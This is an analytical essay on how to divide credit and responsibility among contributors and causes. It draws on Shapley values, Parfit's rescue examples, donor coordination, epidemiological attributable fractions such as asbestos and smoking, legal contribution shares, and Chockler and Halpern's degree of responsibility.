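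The logarithmic law is least reliable for layers that are almost untouched or nearly exhausted. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the law predicts very early in a field and lower very late. Some projects also have increasing returns at first. A half-built refuge, for example, may protect nobody, and a funder who splits a small budget three ways could end up with three unfinished projects. The funder is then choosing between indivisible projects again and has to compare whole sets of them.

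A planner may also be able to choose how many layers to build. *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019) models a fixed budget that can pay for a few strong defences or many weak ones, where even the best defence sometimes fails. In its example, a modest number of medium-strength defences makes a breach less likely than either more, weaker defences or fewer, stronger ones.

### Short and long chains

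So far the rankings have compared projects on a single chain. Suppose instead that there are two separate risks of 1%, one with two necessary stages and the other with ten. For $1 million, a funder can halve the probability of one stage in either chain. Either project would halve a 1% risk, so they tie on marginal risk reduction, at 0.5 percentage points each.

A funder who values each project by its stage's share of responsibility would value the project on the short, two-stage chain five times as much as the one on the long, ten-stage chain. When every stage is necessary, the Shapley value gives each of n stages a share of 1/n. The project on the short chain therefore gets half of the 0.5 points, or 0.25, and the project on the long chain gets a tenth, or 0.05.

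That difference may come only from how finely an analyst divided the risks into stages. Suppose each of the short chain's two stages has a probability of 0.1, and each of the long chain's ten stages has a probability of about 0.631. Five consecutive stages of the long chain have a combined probability of 0.631⁵, or about 0.1, so grouping its ten stages into two sets of five produces the short chain. A project that halves the overall risk is equally useful under either description.

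The same weakness gives contributors a reason to pose as several. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study markets that pay people for supplying training data. If n suppliers are all necessary and one of them poses as k necessary suppliers, its Shapley share grows by a factor of

nk/(n + k − 1).

If there are two suppliers, one of them can raise its share from a half to two thirds by posing as two suppliers, or to nine tenths by posing as nine.

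*False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) finds the same incentive to split for every voter when a vote must be unanimous. If all the voters split themselves equally, each keeps the same share of power as before. Likewise, splitting both stages of a two-stage chain into five leaves each original stage with half the responsibility. But comparisons with other chains are still distorted, because a project at one of the ten new stages gets only a tenth of the responsibility.

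Splitting doesn't always increase a contributor's total share. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a voter gains by splitting into two but loses by splitting into five. Earlier, A's share also fell when two separate teams were both necessary for A. So no simple correction for the number of contributors would work in every case.

Burnat and Davidson propose calculating shares for clusters of accounts that the evidence links to one supplier. Duplicate data can reveal that accounts are linked, but if a supplier splits its data without duplication, identifying the link requires other evidence, such as account records. The equivalent step for a catastrophe is choosing the groups for the Owen value.

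Reducing the short chain's risk sometimes really is five times as cost-effective as reducing the long chain's. Suppose that halving the short chain's risk takes two organisations, each spending $1 million, and halving the long chain's risk takes ten. The full costs are then $2 million and $10 million, so marginal risk reduction per million is 0.25 points for the short chain and 0.05 for the long one, the same figures that equal shares gave. The number of contributors matters here because each one adds to the total cost. In the original comparison, a single payment of $1 million halved the risk in either chain, so dividing by the number of stages counted costs that nobody had to pay.

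A long chain can also be a worse target because more people are already working on it. If teams have halved the probabilities of nine of its ten stages, the remaining risk is 1/512 of 1%, and a tenth team would remove only about 0.001 percentage points. On the short chain, a second team joining the first would remove 0.25 percentage points. But marginal risk reduction already accounts for this overlap, and the difference depends on how many teams are at work, not on how many stages are listed.

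## Which number should guide a decision?

If B and C are already in place, a foundation that pays for A lowers the risk by 0.075 percentage points, although A's Shapley value is 0.133. Suppose the same money could instead lower an unrelated risk by 0.10 points. A foundation that used the Shapley value would pay for A, and the three projects together would remove 0.70 points. If it chose the other option, B and C would still remove 0.625 points, for a total of 0.725.

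The Shapley value is the wrong guide here because the foundation knows that B and C are in place. When several funders decide at the same time, none of them knows this about the others, and they can all end up with a worse result if each works out only what it would add. Philosophers and charity evaluators disagree about which number to use, partly because they have different tasks in mind. *Choosing* means one person deciding, given the best available prediction of what everyone else will do. *Coordinating* means several people deciding together, or situations where they could decide together. *Rewarding* means giving out praise, blame or money for a result.

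### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against what he calls the share-of-the-total view, which credits each member of a group with an equal share of the good the group does. His counterexamples are imaginary rescues.

In the first, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would raise a lift and save them. Five people are available, but one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. If all five go to the platform and the credit is divided equally, each has a share of 20 lives. Since 20 is more than 10, the fifth person should apparently join the others. But the other four would have raised the lift anyway, so joining them saves no more miners and leaves the ten other people to die.

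In the second case, only four people are available and the lift needs all of them. One of them could instead save fifty lives elsewhere. That person's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so the share view favours leaving, but if that person leaves, the hundred miners die.

| | Share from joining | Lives saved alone elsewhere | Total saved by joining | Total saved by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
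| First mission | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Second mission | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Parfit corrects the view in two steps. He first subtracts any loss that a person causes in other people's shares. The fifth rescuer cuts the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20, which cancels the fifth rescuer's own share of 20. He then adds any gain that the person causes in other people's shares. The fourth rescuer in the second mission raises three other shares from zero to 25, so the corrected figure is 25 + 75, or 100.

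Correcting a person's share by adding the changes they cause in everyone else's shares gives their counterfactual impact, which is the total with them minus the total without them. This works for any rule whose shares add up to the total, including the Shapley value. Parfit therefore drops the shares and compares what would happen after each possible act.

Both missions involve a choice, since the rescuer knows what everyone else will do. Sempere (2020) replies in *Shapley Values II* that the Shapley value gives the right answer in both if the calculation includes what the rescuer could do elsewhere. With his inputs, the rescuer's Shapley value favors leaving in the first mission (28 lives, against 26 for joining) and joining in the second (62.5 lives, against 50 for leaving).

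The reply works, but the Shapley value contributes very little to it. The rescuer's decision changes only one input to the value, the total that everyone achieves. Leaving saves ten more lives overall, and the rescuer comes last in one fifth of the orders in the first mission, so leaving raises the rescuer's Shapley value by 10/5, or 2. Anyone who maximises a Shapley value calculated this way is just choosing the larger total, as Parfit recommends.

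### Twenty people and one project

The Shapley value has a stronger case when people need to coordinate. *Shapley values* describes twenty people who can either work together on a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or work alone and produce 10 units each. They would produce 200 units in total by working alone. But each member of the joint project has a counterfactual impact of 100, so Sempere expects people who maximise counterfactual impact to join it. Each member's Shapley value is 5, so people who maximise Shapley value would work alone.

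Whether counterfactual reasoning leads people into the joint project depends on what they expect the others to do. Joining adds 100 if the other nineteen also join and nothing if any of them doesn't, while working alone always adds 10. So joining is better only if the chance that all nineteen will join is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to join. People who expect one another to work alone therefore have no reason to start the project. Once they expect it to go ahead, each has a good reason to stay in it, even though they would do more good if they all left.

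Sempere also claims that if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar, they maximise the total good per dollar. His informal proof treats each dollar as a separate agent. The dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next highest, and so on, which he says maximises the total. He argues that people with whole budgets would distribute the money the same way, because the Shapley value doesn't depend on order.

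Two steps in this argument fail. First, treating each person, rather than each dollar, as one contributor changes the Shapley values, as splitting the vaccinating government into ten agencies did. Sempere later listed this dependence on how contributors are divided as a shortcoming of the Shapley value. Second, working down a ranking doesn't always find the best set of projects when some are all-or-nothing, such as a joint project that needs twenty people and is worth nothing with nineteen.

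In the same example, going by shares can mislead the last person to decide. Suppose nineteen people have committed to the joint project and can't back out. The twentieth's share is still 5, compared with 10 for working alone. If the twentieth leaves because of those figures, the world loses the 100 units and gains only 10.

Sempere's method for the rescue missions would avoid this mistake. The nineteen can now achieve nothing by themselves, so the twentieth person has a Shapley value of 14.5 for joining and 10 for leaving. However, the method always favours whichever option gives the larger total, given what the others do. If all twenty were undecided and expected one another to join, each would join, just as with counterfactual impact, so the method doesn't solve the group's problem. The simple comparison of 5 with 10 is good advice for the group, though not for the last person.

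### Small shares of large benefits

In a more extreme example from the debate, an action costs $2 and completes a project worth $1 billion, but the person who takes it gets only a billionth of the credit. That share is worth $1, less than the action costs, so someone who decided by shares of credit would give up $1 billion to save $2.

The objection depends on everyone else having already paid. If a billion people each had to pay $2, the project would cost $2 billion and produce $1 billion. Comparing each person's $1 share of the benefit with the $2 they pay would correctly show that the group shouldn't start the project. But once everyone else has paid, the last person should pay too, because that $2 secures the whole $1 billion benefit.

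Voting also combines small contributions with a large result. Parfit uses an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. With about two hundred million Americans at the time, the expected benefit of a vote was twice the average benefit to each American of electing the better candidate. An altruist had reason to vote if that average was more than half the burden of voting. Parfit also warns nuclear engineers against ignoring small chances, because if each of many reactor components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will soon be a catastrophe.

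Critics of the Shapley value say it would make voting pointless. Suppose electing the better candidate is worth $10 billion, and the candidate wins with ten million votes, all of them necessary. Each supporter's share is $1,000. If the chance of casting a decisive vote was one in a million, multiplying that chance by the share gives a tenth of a cent, while multiplying it by the full benefit gives $10,000.

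But the first calculation discounts the benefit twice. A voter's Shapley share already reflects the chance of completing the majority when supporters arrive in a random order, so the critics shouldn't multiply it by the chance of being decisive again. A share of $1,000 is a good reason to spend five minutes voting.

A voter deciding whether to go to the polls should use the chance that their vote will change the result. In a state that one party always wins easily, that chance is close to zero, but each winning voter's share of the credit would be about as large as in a close race won with the same number of votes.

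### Commitments that others have already made

The twentieth person, the last payer and the voter all need to know which decisions are still open. In a comment that Sempere quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests using the Shapley value only among people whose decisions are still "live" and treating everyone else's decisions as part of the environment.

He applies this to an example with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each, so the best plan is for one donor to fund Q and the other R. But suppose Bob has already given his money to P and can't get it back. Alice can then add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. Her equal share of P's value would be only 7.5 units, so choosing by shares would lead her to fund Q.

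Under Ord's proposal, Alice is the only contributor whose decision is still open. That leaves only one order to average over, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, which is 15 for P. Ord would also treat Bob's decision as fixed if Bob hadn't given yet but was certain to support P for family reasons.

Sempere objects that this would encourage people to commit early to control other people's money. If Bob cares only about P and knows that Alice will complete whatever he starts, he can pay first, and her $1,000 will go to P too. The world then gets 15 units instead of 20. If Bob knew that Alice would refuse, he would have no reason to put $1,000 into a project that needed $2,000.

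Sempere traces the disagreement to decision theory. Under causal decision theory, Alice should choose the act with the best effects from now on, which is to complete P. Sempere prefers theories under which she should follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, so he may treat Bob's decision as still open even after Bob has paid.

On the causal view, refusing leaves the world 5 units worse off now and can do good only by changing what other donors do later. Refusing may be worthwhile for a foundation that makes grants every year and has a reputation among other funders, but it makes little sense for someone who will never face such a choice again.

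GiveWell faced a version of this problem in 2014. It thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, should receive about $6 million, while one donor wanted it to receive up to $8 million. The donor told GiveWell about a planned gift of $1 million. If GiveWell had taken that gift as given, it would have directed less money to SCI, leaving it with about $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received about $7 million. By taking other people's plans as given, GiveWell would have punished the donor for sharing them.

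Sempere's solution gives each party the value of what it would have achieved alone, plus half of whatever extra they achieve together. If the donor had no good alternative, this means giving half the million to SCI and half to GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity that is GiveWell's alternative in his model. GiveWell had also split the difference. The Shapley value is useful here because the two parties are negotiating over a gain they can only achieve together, and neither has to accept the other's plan.

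### When everyone is still deciding

Now suppose Alice and Bob each press a red or a green button, and together their choices determine how many chickens they save.

| | Bob presses red | Bob presses green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses red | 3 | 2 |
| Alice presses green | 2 | 4 |

Suppose Alice goes first and is 99% sure that Bob will press red whatever she does. She expects red to save 2.99 chickens on average and green to save 2.02, so she presses red. Bob sees this and also presses red, because green would now save only two. Each made the best choice given what they believed or saw, but together they saved three chickens when they could have saved four.

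Red is Alice's better choice only if she thinks Bob is more than two-thirds likely to press red whatever she does. But if Bob can see her choice and wants to save as many chickens as possible, he will copy her, so pressing green would have saved four. Alice made the same mistake as an evaluator who imagines removing one funder and assumes that the others won't respond.

If they press at the same moment, Bob can't respond to Alice's choice. When each expects the other to press red, neither can improve the result by switching to green alone, so they need to talk beforehand. If Bob persuades Alice to press green and does the same, they save four chickens instead of three, so persuading her has a counterfactual impact of one chicken. He should consider this option along with the two buttons.

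Parfit concludes from a game with the same structure that someone whose act had the best consequences, given what others did, may still have failed to do what they ought to do. He says they should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. In the twenty-person example, persuading everyone to leave the joint project would be worth 100 units, ten times what one person produces alone.

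*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a defence of counterfactual reasoning, considers four people who each have the choice from Parfit's second mission. If all four join, they save 100 lives. If they all work alone, they save 50 each, or 200 altogether. What one of them should do depends on how the other three behave:

| The other three | Total saved by joining | Total saved by working alone |
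|---|---|---|
| Join whatever this person does | 100 | 50 |
| Work alone whatever this person does | 150 | 200 |
| Do the same as this person | 100 | 200 |

The essay mistakenly describes the first case as 200 lives against 100, but its advice to join is correct. It says that every apparent counterexample to the counterfactual view fails once people work out the counterfactuals properly.

That is true of each person's choice. But if all four correctly predict that the others will join, each makes the right choice and together they save half as many lives as they could have. To do better, they would have to consider talking to one another, as Parfit recommends, because their predictions are already correct.

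### Several teams with the same goal

A similar dispute arose over research teams whose work may prove redundant. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual reasoning undervalues the makers of Covid vaccines, because each main Western vaccine seems to add little if the others would have existed anyway.

In its simplified example, three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. If the other two are sure to try, a team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Suppose a vaccine is worth three times what one team costs. A 12.5% chance then doesn't justify the cost, so all three teams may stay out, even though a single team working alone would have an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

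One commenter replied that the 12.5% figure applies only if the other two teams are certain to try, which they may not be if they are making the same calculation. The commenter added that three teams with the same goal could talk and agree on how many should go ahead.

The commenter then gave an example in which success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2:

| Teams that try | Chance of at least one success | Expected benefit | Total cost | Net benefit | Added by the last team |
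|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

Each team's Shapley value is the average of the last column, or one third of a unit. If teams take part whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three do, and the net benefit is 1 instead of 2. This also counts against Sempere's claim that people who follow their Shapley values reach the best total. A third team that knew the other two were going ahead could see from its counterfactual impact of −1 that it should stay out.

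Another commenter pointed out that the Shapley values sum to the total. Someone who wants the best total therefore has to estimate that total anyway, and dividing it up adds nothing to the decision.

The post's author had called the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. After this exchange, the author conceded that it was "the wrong tool" but still objected that telling funders to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to get the right answer, which doesn't help them cooperate. For example, if GiveWell counts its malaria grants as valuable only when other funders don't cut back in response, it has a reason to steer those funders' spending instead of planning with them.

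The author also recommended the literature on cooperation between utilitarians, including Donald Regan's 1980 work. Regan proposed that people who are willing to cooperate should identify one another and then together do whatever is best, given how everyone else will behave. This handles both versions of the twenty-person example. If all twenty are willing and undecided, they should work alone and produce 200. If nineteen have committed and can't change course, the twentieth should join them.

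### Benefits that depend on a threshold

Evaluators can also misjudge joint projects when they estimate the value of the next donation from the results of earlier ones. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this method "myopic marginalism". It works reasonably well for bednets, because the next thousand nets usually do about as much good as the last thousand, but it fails when a project achieves nothing until enough people contribute.

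Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer who needs two workers to lift a lump of rock. One worker alone can't lift it. If the farmer concludes that adding another worker won't help either, she never hires anyone. She has to compare groups of different sizes, and hiring two workers is worthwhile if the cleared field is worth more than their wages.

Social customs can have a similar threshold. Families in China kept binding their daughters' feet partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry as long as other families continued the practice. Foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. A campaign against such a custom might appear to achieve nothing until shortly before it succeeds.

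Côté and Steuwer say the Shapley value would in principle give the right estimates, but that calculating it requires knowing what many hypothetical groups would achieve. Usually nobody knows where the threshold is. They conclude that evaluators can't reliably compare these campaigns with bednets, and that donors may reasonably support either.

They criticize the forecast, though, and a donor can make a different forecast without dividing any credit. Suppose a campaign will succeed once enough people join, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. The first person to join has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it succeed. If 900 people have joined without success, the number needed must be between 901 and 1,000, so the next person's chance is 1 in 100, which makes their contribution ten times as valuable as the first.

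The lack of results might also mean that the campaign can never work. If there was an even chance of that at the start, the next person's chance of tipping it still rises, but only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,100. These figures depend entirely on assumptions about the threshold, and Côté and Steuwer say donors lack information about it. Using the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact wouldn't give donors that information.

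### Paying for results

The arguments about shares look different when the task is to reward people. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* criticises the philosopher Leif Wenar for asking whether a donor who pays for a bednet deserves all the credit for the child it saves. Wenar mentions that other people developed the nets and that the mother chose to use one. A commenter on the essay replies that Wenar was talking about credit, whereas Parfit's argument is about decisions. Both can be right, because the child would have died without the donation, which is a reason to donate, and the mother still deserves some of the credit.

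The same essay compares paying a person $100 to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot $100 to deliver it. Under the share view, the donor gets half the credit in the first case and all of it in the second. It would be absurd to choose the robot for that reason. But someone handing out a prize would have good reason to give part of it to the person and none to the robot.

Parfit also describes a third rescue mission, in which five people stand on the platform although four would be enough. Together they save a hundred lives, but no individual makes a difference. If all five arrived at once, Sempere would credit each with 20 lives. If four were already there when the fifth arrived, he would credit those four with 25 each and the fifth with none. This departs from the ordinary Shapley value, which ignores order, but it's a sensible way to credit rescuers because it doesn't reward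 anyone for joining a rescue that already has enough people.

Paying people according to their counterfactual impact can create worse incentives. In another of Sempere's examples, one person kills someone and another brings the victim back to life. If the victim's life is worth 100 units and the second person would always revive the victim, the killer's counterfactual impact is zero and the reviver's is 100. The two could repeat this and collect 100 units each time without doing any good. Their Shapley values are −50 and 50, so if they were paid by Shapley value, they would earn nothing in total.

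But the Shapley value doesn't measure effort either. Sempere describes a man who hears about a charitable project and calls a friend, who then contributes all of the $1,000 and 100 hours of work it needs. In a second version, the caller pays half the money and does half the work. The call was necessary in both versions, so the caller gets half the credit in each. Sempere would like a rule that gives more credit to the caller who shared the work, but such a rule would have to give up at least one of the properties that define the Shapley value.

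## Can an outcome be divided among causes that were all needed?

If four organisations were all necessary for a policy change, the Shapley value gives each of them a quarter of the credit. That may be a fair way to divide a prize, but it doesn't follow that each organisation produced a quarter of the change, as one of four bakers might bake a quarter of the loaves. The quarter may be only a convention for sharing credit. Epidemiologists and courts have worked on this problem for decades, because most diseases and many injuries have several causes and people want to know how much each one contributed.

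### Component causes

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a disease as the result of a *sufficient cause*, a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce it. Each condition is a *component cause*. Rothman introduced this model in 1976, according to *Educational note*. The same disease can have several sufficient causes, but within any one of them every component is necessary. The three stages of the running example are the components of one sufficient cause of extinction.

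The components don't have to act at the same time. In one of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury damages a person's balance, and years later that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both component causes of the broken hip.

Phenylketonuria shows why it's hard to divide a disease among its causes. People with phenylketonuria inherit a genetic fault that stops their bodies from breaking down phenylalanine, a substance found in most dietary protein. The build-up can cause intellectual disability, which a suitable diet prevents. The disability therefore requires both the genetic fault and an ordinary diet, though many people regard the disease as purely genetic. Because both are necessary, all of the harm is due to each of them.

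When an outcome needs several factors, the one that looks like the cause can depend on which one varies. Chickens with certain genes develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees only one breed develop yellow legs and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible breed, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Rothman and Greenland say there is no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation to either genes or diet.

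### Attributable fractions

An *attributable fraction* is the fraction of cases that would not have occurred without a particular cause:

attributable fraction = (risk − risk without the cause) ÷ risk

The attributable fraction is naive counterfactual impact expressed as a fraction of the total, and it fails to add up for the same reason: each necessary cause is credited with the whole outcome. In phenylketonuria, the gene and the diet each have an attributable fraction of 100%. *The causal pie model* gives Rothman's example of a house light that needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a power grid and a power source, and describes the system as containing "500% causality". Saracci and Vineis (2007), in *Disease proportions attributable to environment*, note that if scientists knew every cause of a disease, and the causes didn't all act independently, the fractions would have to sum to more than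 100%.

In the 1970s an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and argued that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious, because smoking and a workplace chemical can both be necessary for the same tumour, which then counts towards both percentages. For the same reason, showing that other organisations' claims already add up to 100% does not refute a laboratory's claim to have prevented a pandemic.

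Shares sometimes add up to too much only because of an arithmetic error. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, imagine that 20% of a population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, 30% has another that triples it, and nobody has both. They calculate attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to more than the true total of about 44%. No case is counted twice, since the exposures have no cases in common. The sum is too high because the formula they use for each exposure leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the denominator. Dividing by all the cases gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%.

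The overlap between real causes can be large. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, use worldwide figures for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% are attributable to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These sum to 115.8%. If the five factors occur independently and each multiplies the death rate, removing all of them would prevent 74.6% of the deaths.

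Lee and Wu sort those deaths by the combination of factors each one required, just as the 1,000 futures were sorted earlier by which interventions would have been enough. Deaths that required only one of the five factors make up 41.9% of the total, and those that required two or more make up 32.7%. Splitting each shared death equally among the factors it required would lower smoking's figure from 39.1% to 26.6%. But an equal split goes beyond their model, which, they note, shows which factors were involved in a group of deaths but not how much each contributed.

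### Asbestos and smoking

In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published a comparison of asbestos insulation workers with more than 73,000 other men. *Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984) reproduces their lung cancer death rates, which they adjusted for age:

| | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Relative to men with neither exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither asbestos nor smoking | 11 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 5.2 |
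| Smoking only | 123 | 10.9 |
| Asbestos and smoking | 602 | 53.2 |

If the differences between the groups are entirely causal, the men with both exposures would have had a death rate of 123 instead of 602 without asbestos, so asbestos accounts for 479 of the 602 deaths, or 80%. Without smoking, their rate would have been 58, so smoking accounts for 544, or 90%. The two fractions sum to 170%.

Of the 602 deaths, 11 would have occurred with neither exposure. Asbestos alone adds 47, and smoking alone adds 112 (the published figure is 111, calculated before rounding). The remaining 432 deaths, 72% of the total, required both exposures. Both fractions include all 432.

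Removing either exposure works almost exactly like an independent intervention on one stage of a chain. Removing asbestos leaves 20% of the risk, and removing smoking leaves just under 10%. If these reductions were independent, removing both would leave a rate of about 12, and the observed rate with neither exposure is 11. Therefore, 479 and 544 are first-in values, and 47 and 112 are the corresponding last-in values.

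The size of the shared part depends heavily on the study. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers' lung cancer death risk* describes later research in which asbestos again raised non-smokers' risk 5.2-fold, but smokers with asbestos exposure had a risk just over 28 times as high, about half the earlier figure. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pools 17 studies. In those that followed groups over time, the risk was 2.72 times as high with asbestos alone, 6.42 times with smoking alone and 8.90 times with both. On those figures, only about 9% of the deaths among men with both exposures required both. The two attributable fractions fall to 28% and 69%, which add up to less than 100% even though they still count some deaths twice.

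### Fractions that add up

Epidemiologists can make the fractions add up by removing the causes one at a time. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) defines a cause's *sequential attributable fraction* as the further fall in risk from removing that cause after some set of others, divided by the original risk. These fractions sum to the fraction attributable to all the causes together, whatever the order of removal.

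The statisticians Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential attributable fractions in 1995, using an earlier study of chronic cough as an example. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust gets the remaining 10%. Eide and Gefeller also proposed the *average attributable fraction*, which is a cause's sequential fraction averaged over every possible order of removal. It is the Shapley value of a game in which the value of each group of causes is the fraction of cases that removing the whole group would prevent. In Hammond's data, smoking gets 54% of the deaths among men with both exposures and asbestos gets 44%. The other 2% would have occurred without either exposure.

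The average is harder to calculate when one cause changes another. A better diet, for example, prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so a later programme against high blood pressure would prevent fewer. Ferguson and colleagues say that the usual calculations miss this second effect. They used a study of patients in 32 countries to model how ten risk factors for stroke influence one another, then simulated removing the factors in different orders. Because ten factors can be removed in millions of orders, they recommend sampling at least 1,000 at random.

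Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide the fraction using only the order in which the causes occur. In one of their examples, smoking during pregnancy can lead to low birthweight, and both raise the risk of mild intellectual disability. They first give the earlier cause its whole attributable fraction, including any harm it does by making the later cause more common. They then remove that influence from the data before calculating the later cause's fraction.

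In one invented dataset, the earlier cause makes the later one 1.2 times as common. Mason and Tu attribute 26.67% of cases to the earlier cause. They then reduce the number of people with both causes from 500 to about 417, the number there would have been without the earlier cause's influence on the later one. In the adjusted data, the later cause accounts for another 18.33% of the original cases, for a total of 45%.

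This method gives the first stage of a strict chain, in which no stage can occur without the one before it, 100% of the credit and the later stages nothing. The Barlow-Proschan index from reliability engineering gives all the credit to the last stage of the same chain. Both divisions add up to 100%, so that can't be enough to make a division right.

Mason and Tu also allow a separate share for the interaction between causes. In one of their examples that share is 6.59%, because the two causes together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. For causes that are both necessary and don't influence each other, like the gene and the diet in phenylketonuria, their formulas would give each cause 100% and the interaction minus 100%. These shares add up to 100%, but they don't divide the outcome between the causes.

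### What courts divide

Because but-for causes can go back indefinitely, courts usually limit liability to results that a person could reasonably have foreseen. They often don't need to work out each wrongdoer's share to compensate a victim, because each may owe the full amount. The victim can collect that amount only once, but a defendant who has paid it all can often sue the others for *contribution*, meaning their shares, which the court then has to determine.

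The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey have used cooperative game theory to work out what those shares should be when several wrongs happen in sequence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, proposes dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Dehez and Ferey argue that a weighted version of the Shapley value reproduces these two steps.

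Suppose a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, causing $30,000 of harm, and a hospital then treats the leg negligently, causing another $60,000. The driver alone caused the first $30,000. The other $60,000 required both wrongs, because the pedestrian wouldn't have been in hospital without the accident. The ordinary Shapley value splits that $60,000 equally, so the driver pays $60,000 in total and the hospital $30,000. If the court decides the hospital was twice as much to blame as the driver for the additional harm, the hospital pays $40,000 and the driver $50,000.

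The evidence determines that the driver owes the first $30,000. Splitting the other $60,000 requires a judgement about fault, and a more detailed account of how the injury happened wouldn't replace that judgement.

The same method divides responsibility for an extinction unequally if the earlier stages do harm of their own. Suppose a catastrophe kills a million people when it strikes, another billion when it becomes global, and the remaining seven billion in the final stage. If each loss is split equally among the stages it required, the first two stages are each responsible for about 2.83 billion deaths and the last for about 2.33 billion.

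A court has to decide whether something was a cause before it can assign it a share of the outcome. In lung cancer cases, causation can be impossible to observe. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, argues that when someone has been exposed to both asbestos and smoking, nobody can separate their effects in that person, and that the cancer is probably "the singular result of the two factors acting together". Death rates alone can't establish that the two acted together in every patient, since even in Hammond's data some of the deaths among men with both exposures would have occurred without asbestos.

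Some people use a statistical rule instead. If an exposure doubles the rate of a disease, half the cases among exposed people wouldn't have occurred without it. They treat this as a 50% chance that the exposure caused a particular patient's disease and compare it with the civil standard of proof. In Hammond's data, asbestos raises a smoker's death rate 4.9-fold, so a smoker's claim would easily meet that standard. In the pooled studies, it raises the rate only 1.39-fold, which implies a 28% chance, so the same claim would fail.

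The review reports strong criticism of this rule. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argues that the chance of causation can exceed 50% at doses well below the one that doubles the rate. One reason is that an exposure may bring forward a cancer that would have developed later anyway, and such a cancer doesn't always show up as an extra case. Some civil courts have accepted an increase of only 10% as evidence of a material contribution to a disease, without treating the exposure as its sole cause.

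### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that doesn't try to divide a total. They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before an event became a but-for cause of the outcome. If that number is k, the event's *degree of responsibility* is

1 ÷ (k + 1).

In a vote won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching sides. In a vote won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

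When all the stages of a catastrophe occur, each is a but-for cause without any other change (k = 0), so each has a responsibility of 1. When several blocks are in place and any one of them would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, a block becomes a but-for cause of the prevention only once the others are removed.

| | But-for test | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 stages that all occurred | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
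| Each of 3 blocks that would each have been enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure matches the but-for test for the stages and the Shapley value for the blocks. It doesn't show how to divide a fixed sum, because the three stages' responsibilities add up to 3.

In 2010, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested whether people judge responsibility this way. Each participant joined a team with three computer players, and all four counted the triangles in complicated diagrams. Three groups of participants played under different rules for combining the four answers into a team result. After each round, participants assigned responsibility to every player. Their judgements depended on the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the other models the researchers tested.

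With Ro'i Zultan, they later ran three experiments on teams in which some players were complements, who helped the team only if both succeeded, and others were substitutes, where one success was enough. When a team lost, people blamed a failing player more if that player's complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. This makes sense if people base blame on how close the player came to changing the result. When a complement had succeeded, the player's own success would have completed the pair, but when a substitute had succeeded, it would have added nothing.

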